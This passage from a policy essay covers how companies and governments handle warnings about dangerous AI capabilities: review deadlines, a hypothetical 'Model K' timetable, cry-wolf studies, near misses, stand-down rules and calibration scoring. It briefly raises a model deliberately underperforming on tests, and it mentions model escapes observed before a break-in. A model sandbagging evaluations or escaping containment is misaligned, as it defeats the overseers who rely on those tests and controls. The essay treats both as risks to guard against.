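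Even a well-run system can leak. O'Brien and colleagues describe several disincentives to reporting to government, and the fear of losing trade secrets is among the most understandable. A file of ambiguous warnings would also show thieves which models are most worth stealing. In the cryptography case, anyone who learned the secret early could have profited by selling bitcoin. The coordinator should therefore log everyone who reads a report and send each agency only what it needs. But a similar rule kept a warning from the Army's intelligence staff before Pearl Harbor. Officials should decide who needs a report based on who could use it to defend something, not on rank.

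Some critics worry more about the government than about the models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies without fixing the weak computer systems that attackers exploit. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June executive order as part of a pattern of governing by broad discretion instead of ordinary rules. An administration that has the power to switch off dangerous models can also use it against owners it dislikes.

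Rasser's proposed limits would reduce this danger a good deal. When a credible and acute threat appears, the agency would have 72 hours to test the specific claim, after which it could impose a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to produce a written finding with independent support. If it missed a deadline the order would lapse, and the company could go to court. He also wants the remedy to fit the problem:

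- For a narrow jailbreak, a fix and closer monitoring.
- For a moderate increase in what attackers can do, narrower access and better records of use.
- For a high-risk capability whose safeguards people can bypass, temporary restrictions until the developer repairs them.
- For an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

On this scale, Amazon's report would have warranted a fix and monitoring, which is roughly what the government and Anthropic ended up with after 18 days.

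A government's order should lapse if the review misses its deadline, whereas earlier sections recommended that restrictions inside a company stay in place after a missed deadline. The rules differ because a company controls its own tests and can finish them late on purpose, and because the state's orders bind people who did not agree to them. But a company could also delay the government's review by withholding evidence, so the clock should stop for as long as it does so.

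### The first hours, days and weeks

An official who takes the call about Model K could follow this timetable, which combines Rasser's deadlines with the lessons of June and December.

| When | What officials should do |
|---|---|
| First four hours | Record the time of the call and name one official to handle the case. Get the original warning, not a summary. Ask the company to confirm its restrictions in writing and preserve its logs. |
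| First day | Tell CAISI, which can judge the evidence, and CISA, which can help protect likely targets. Speak directly to the author of the warning and to the colleague who disagrees. |
| Within 72 hours | Have testers outside the company repeat the most important result and run the same test on models that are already public. Write down a probability of danger and the reasons for it. |
| First week | Bring together the agencies with relevant powers or expertise. Choose the mildest measure that deals with the danger, with an end date. Brief allied governments whose systems may be exposed. |
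| Within 30 days | Give the company a written finding that it can challenge, and publish an unclassified version. |

The call came on Thursday, so the 72-hour limit falls on Sunday, two days before the second team reports. Officials lose little by waiting until Tuesday, because the developer has already taken the model off the internet and limited access to twelve people. They would have to move faster if the 400 engineers were still using it. Officials should therefore ask what the model can reach now before asking what it might be able to do.

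If the company has imposed suitable restrictions itself, the government should usually ask for a written promise to keep them and for notice before anyone lifts them. Also issuing an order would add legal risk and discourage other companies from contacting the government. Officials need to know beforehand which power they would use, and who would sign, if the company refused or quietly restored access. In June, Commerce used the power it had available, and this affected hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with Amazon's report.

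Deciding when to tell the hospitals is harder. A general alert on Thursday might cause alarm and reveal that such a model exists. The most useful advice would be to install overdue security updates, and CISA could send that advice at once without mentioning Model K. If the second test goes badly, or if anyone outside the company may have had access to the model, the hospitals should get a specific warning the same day, with the flaws to fix and a person to call.

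## Handling false alarms and standing down

Suppose the second team's test of Model K finds nothing on Tuesday, and neither do later tests. The developer has kept 400 engineers waiting, officials in Washington have given up a weekend, and the danger was probably never there. A board that acts on probabilities as low as 3% will often be in this position. It then has to lift the restrictions safely and take the next warning as seriously as this one.

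### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory and described the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later repeated it. Their heart rate and skin response indicated less fear the second time. But people can feel less afraid and still respond sensibly, as most office workers do after many fire drills.

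About three in four American tornado warnings are false, so researchers can study the effects of false alarms outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, after allowing for their strength, their frequency and the length of advance warning.

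*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's rate of false tornado warnings did not predict whether residents said they had taken precautions. The survey covered about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in their counties had been false over the previous five years, but residents guessed 39%, and their guesses had almost no correlation with the true figures. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had taken precautions, perhaps because those who take cover every time are the ones who notice when no tornado comes.

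These results are hard to reconcile. An earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues, which Lim and colleagues cite, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Deaths are also better evidence than people's reports of their own behaviour. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe what the victims thought or did, and it is unclear how the false alarm rate would change residents' behaviour when they misjudge it so badly. The effect is probably real in some places, but a high false alarm rate doesn't automatically produce it.

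In a laboratory experiment described in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) varied the rate of false alarms. Students decided whether to salt roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised students to salt when the chance of frost reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on their group. Among the 354 students in the analysis, those with the 10% threshold, who had the most false alarms, trusted the advice least and made the worst decisions.

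*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students received advice based on the probability of frost. Raising the threshold for advising action from 20% to 30%, as an adviser worried about crying wolf might do, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing students the probability beside the advice worked much better, and at the 20% threshold it removed almost half of their avoidable losses.

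Probabilities can also mislead. In related experiments, students who read that the chance of frost was around 20% chose to salt the roads less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was still the better choice. A director who reads "10%" may likewise fail to act when she should. The warning should therefore include the threshold for acting next to the estimate.

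A betting game gave similar results. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students decided 100 times whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. When protection was expensive, most students normally took the risk. When a forecast implied that they should pay, they did so in 88% of cases if it gave the probability, 82% if it gave both the probability and a recommendation, and only 62% if it gave just a recommendation. Students were less willing to depart from their usual choice after forecasts had turned out wrong, especially if they had received only recommendations. Explaining how the experimenters calculated the recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

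People may also keep obeying an unreliable alarm, but more slowly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded falsely in 32 of 80 trials. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose alarm was perfect. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were apparently checking the gauge before they acted. But they judged the gauge less accurately than students with no alarm, and followed the target worse even when the alarm was silent.

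A board should check before acting when it has time. The experiment is more worrying for the staff who respond to monitoring alerts, because they have other work to do and, at OpenAI, only 30 minutes to respond.

The reason for a false alarm also affects how people respond to later ones. In a driving simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) gave some of their 64 drivers a collision alarm that was right only five times in 17. One group got false alarms at random, and these drivers lost trust in the system and responded to it less. Another group got needless alarms set off by something visible, such as a car parking ahead, and these drivers became more trusting and more willing to respond.

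### What this means for a few expert directors

Most of these studies tested students, drivers or the public, and professionals can behave differently. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from real operations, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

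Air traffic controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge each alert for themselves. The people who test models are in a similar position, but directors depend on what others tell them, much as a household depends on a tornado siren. Directors have some advantages over the household, because they receive few warnings, get the reasons in writing and can question the author.

Boards receive so few warnings that directors are more likely to remember who was wrong than how often warnings are wrong. Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, lost his influence over colleagues after a single mistaken alert in May 1973. No experiment has tested this on a company board, so it is a guess from one case, but it suggests that a board should worry less about its total number of false alarms than about how each one affects the standing of the person who raised it. Stating a probability protects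 that person, because finding nothing does not prove a 30% estimate wrong. Explaining afterwards what set off the alarm also helps.

### Warnings that come too early

Cynthia Grabo, who analysed warnings for the US Defense Department for 30 years, thought timing was among the hardest things to predict. She explains in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that good analysts are particularly likely to seem to raise false alarms, because they notice preparations early. The enemy may then wait for supplies, better weather or the outcome of negotiations. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. An informant in German military intelligence passed several of the dates to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Each warning was correct when he gave it but seemed false a few days later. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French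 nor the Dutch had put their forces on alert.

Grabo did not think analysts could avoid this by holding warnings back. She wanted leaders to understand that dates are unreliable and that a delay is no reason to relax.

AI companies should expect the same problem. A researcher may correctly see that a line of models is getting close to a dangerous capability but wrongly think the current model already has it. If the board files her warning as false, it may discount her next one, which is more likely to be right. The record should therefore distinguish "not this model" from "no reason for concern", and the company should repeat the test on the next model without waiting for another warning. She can help by saying how likely the capability is now and by a later date, such as "30% now, 60% within six months".

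### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Programmers replied that their repairs had prevented the failures. Some countries that did far less also had few serious failures, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary, but nobody can tell how much because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

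A successful warning can look like a false alarm because the event it warned of was prevented. People often call this the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists coined the term for a different problem. Grønning and Stenslie, writing for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, say that an intelligence service may then become more cautious about warning, and leaders may trust it less. Grabo adds that success is hard to prove, since "a non-event attracts no attention".

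Unlike generals, an AI company can keep a copy of Model K as it was when the warning arrived and test it later with better methods, in a sealed environment and without the new safeguards. Those safeguards may have prevented a break-in, but they did not change whether the model could carry one out. The company should therefore judge the warning by whether the model had that ability, even if no harm occurred.

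### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported “no strong evidence of misuse so far”. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own version of similar size.

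When OpenAI restricted GPT-2, many researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and journalists reported that the model was "too dangerous to release". Critics have cited GPT-2 ever since when an AI company restricts a model. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive made much the same accusation about Anthropic's presentation of Mythos.

OpenAI was less certain in 2019 than the headlines implied. It called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. The fear of misuse was also more premature than foolish. In May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, identified 49 sites that appeared to be written almost entirely by AI, though by models much stronger than GPT-2.

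Defenders of such restrictions reply that a company can take precautions without predicting danger, just as a driver can wear a seat belt without expecting a crash. A company that restricts a model at a 10% chance of danger expects the danger to be absent nine times in ten. Grabo makes a similar distinction. She thought analysts would lose all credibility if they always presented the worst case, but that even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to make commanders disperse the fleet.

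The reply is correct but easy to abuse. A company that says only that it cannot rule out a danger will never be wrong, so nobody can learn from its record whether to believe it. It also gets the publicity whether or not the danger is real. If it gave a probability and a date with each warning, outsiders could check its accuracy over time.

The public record is still too short to support either side. OpenAI found no serious misuse of GPT-2 in nine months. Nobody has established whether Claude Opus 4 could have helped someone build a weapon. Astra did have the hacking ability that OpenAI had suspected less than four weeks earlier, so someone who had learned from GPT-2 to ignore such announcements would have been wrong about Astra.

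### Near misses

People easily confuse false alarms with near misses because nothing terrible happens in either. But in a near miss the danger was real, and luck or a last safeguard prevented the harm. A board should become less worried after a false alarm and more worried after a near miss.

People tend to treat near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm. The risk felt smaller to those who learned that the rover had come through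 earlier storms unharmed, and they were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same estimate of the chance of damage.

Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 launches with usable pictures, according to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA managers made the mistake of treating the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and NASA continued flying before it had found the cause.

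On 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. As on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove there was a danger, and they could not do so without pictures. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on 1 February as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

An AI company is likely to have many incidents like the escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. After each one, staff should write down what prevented harm and whether anyone had designed it to. If it was luck, they should escalate the incident as a warning, even if it caused no damage.

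### How to stand down

The board should write the conditions for lifting a measure on the day it imposes the measure, before anyone has a result to argue about. For Model K, the committee could add this to its order:

> These restrictions reflect an estimated 30% chance that Model K can break into well-defended networks. If the estimate falls to 10%, fifty engineers may use the model without internet access. If it falls below 3%, all 400 may use it, without internet access for the first two weeks. The head of biology testing, who took no part in this decision and has no role in the launch, will judge whether each condition holds and give her reasons in writing. If there is a serious monitoring alert at any stage, the original restrictions will apply again until the committee has met.

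A clean result on Tuesday would lower the estimate to 10%, so fifty engineers could start work. Another clean result, from an independent test with the error rates assumed earlier, would lower it to about 2.4%, so the rest could return.

Someone other than the original decision-maker should judge whether the conditions for lifting the restrictions have been met. A director who voted for the restrictions may want to be proved right, or may be so embarrassed by a false alarm that she ends them too quickly. The head of the launch has an obvious interest in ending them. The reviewer need not be an outsider, but she must understand test results and have nothing to gain from either answer. Lifting the restrictions before she is satisfied should require both the chief executive and the committee to agree, as proposed earlier.

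She will also need the estimates and reasons that the directors wrote down when they first considered the warning, because once the tests find no danger, several directors will sincerely remember having doubted the warning from the start.

Restoring access in stages, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos in June, limits the damage if the reviewer is wrong. Stages are most useful when each one produces new evidence. Fifty engineers will give the model tasks that no tester thought of, and the monitors will record how it behaves. Waiting an extra week does little good unless someone reviews those records.

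A test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence if the model could have underperformed on purpose, just as Egypt's 1973 announcement that it had sent reservists home was poor evidence of peaceful intentions. A company should avoid standing down based only on evidence that the model could have manipulated.

The company also has to tell people that the alarm is over. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to mobile phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm. An AI company should draft its stand-down notice when it drafts the original order. The notice should go to everyone who heard the warning, including officials and any hospitals that CISA alerted. It should explain what the company feared,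 what set off the alarm and what the tests found, because drivers in Lees and Lee's study forgave the needless alarms they could understand. If the person who wrote the warning was right to speak up, the notice should say so plainly.

### Keeping score over ten warnings

A company can judge the accuracy of 30% warnings only by looking at many of them together. If an author is well calibrated, about three in ten of the warnings they rate at 30% should turn out to be real. To check this, the company has to log every warning with its probability, a precise description of the capability, the name of the person who will judge the outcome, and the deadline for that judgment.

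Suppose a company has logged ten warnings over three years, with these invented results:

| Stated chance of danger | Warnings | Danger was real | Danger was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The stated chances add up to 3 expected dangers (4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7), and three were real. A newspaper could still report that seven of the company's ten warnings were false.

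The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures such a record with one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a real danger counts as 1 and an absent one as 0. A lower score is better. A 10% warning about an absent danger scores 0.1² = 0.01, and a 30% warning about a real one scores 0.7² = 0.49. The average over these ten warnings is about 0.10. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, always saying 90% would have scored 0.57, and always saying 1% would have scored 0.29.

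The person who always said 1% scored better than the alarmist but would have led the board to miss all three dangers. The Brier score weights both kinds of error equally, so a company also needs to count what each error cost. In the earlier figures, a two-week pause costs $50 million and averts $1.5 billion of expected loss if the danger is real. A board that paused after all ten warnings would have spent $500 million and averted $4.5 billion, a net gain of $4 billion. A board that paused only for the two warnings at 70% would have had no false alarms but gained only $2.9 billion, because it missed the third danger.

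When the first board paused for the four 10% warnings, each pause had an expected gain of $100 million, although in hindsight ignoring those warnings would have saved $200 million. Directors should judge past decisions by what the board knew at the time. If they judge by outcomes, they will learn to ignore 10% warnings, including any that are real.

A good record therefore has to contain false alarms whenever a miss is much worse than an unnecessary precaution. In LeClerc's experiment, 64% of the computer's recommendations to salt were false alarms at the threshold that gave the best financial result. A company with no false alarms has probably set its threshold too high. American tornado forecasters raised theirs and missed more tornadoes as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

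Ten warnings are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a fairly good one. Even if the stated chances in the table were exactly right, the number of real dangers could easily range from one to five. A company can collect evidence faster by asking its testers to predict smaller things, such as whether the second team's test will go badly. It could also pool its results with other companies without naming the models.

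Some warnings will never get a clear outcome. The company should list these as unresolved rather than count them as false. After every incident, it should also ask whether anyone saw it coming and kept quiet, because a log of warnings doesn't include misses. Nobody's bonus should depend on their personal score, because someone who loses money for every false alarm will stop reporting anything they think is less than 50% likely.

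### Exercises between real events

Serious warnings are rare, so most of the people who must handle one will be doing so for the first time. Exercises can reveal a broken step while nothing is at stake. In the simplest exercise, the safety committee's chair gives a researcher a realistic but invented test result and asks her to report it through the normal route. The chair then records how long the warning takes to arrive, who changed its wording and whether it still includes the original probability estimate. Only two or three people should know about the exercise beforehand.

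Another exercise tests whether the company can do what the board orders. Staff choose a harmless model that 400 people use, limit access to twelve people, and check whether anyone else can still reach it through an old account or a forgotten copy. They should then restore access in stages, because this may be slow and confused if the company has only practised cutting access.

Directors need practice with ambiguous evidence. In a two-hour exercise, they could receive a warning, a conflicting second opinion and a late test result, and write down their estimates after each. In some exercises, the right decision should be to do nothing or to lift a measure. If every exercise ends in a catastrophe, directors will learn that stopping is always the safe answer, a lesson they may not believe when a real executive is asking for a release. Officials could join once a year to test the telephone numbers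 and decide who would sign an order.

During an exercise, staff can mistake a real warning for part of it. On the morning of 11 September 2001, American air defence staff were in the middle of an exercise when air traffic controllers called to report a hijacking. The staff who took the call asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". The controllers answered at once, so the question caused little delay. An AI company should agree on a phrase that staff use only for real warnings, and give one person the authority to end any exercise as soon as a real warning arrives.
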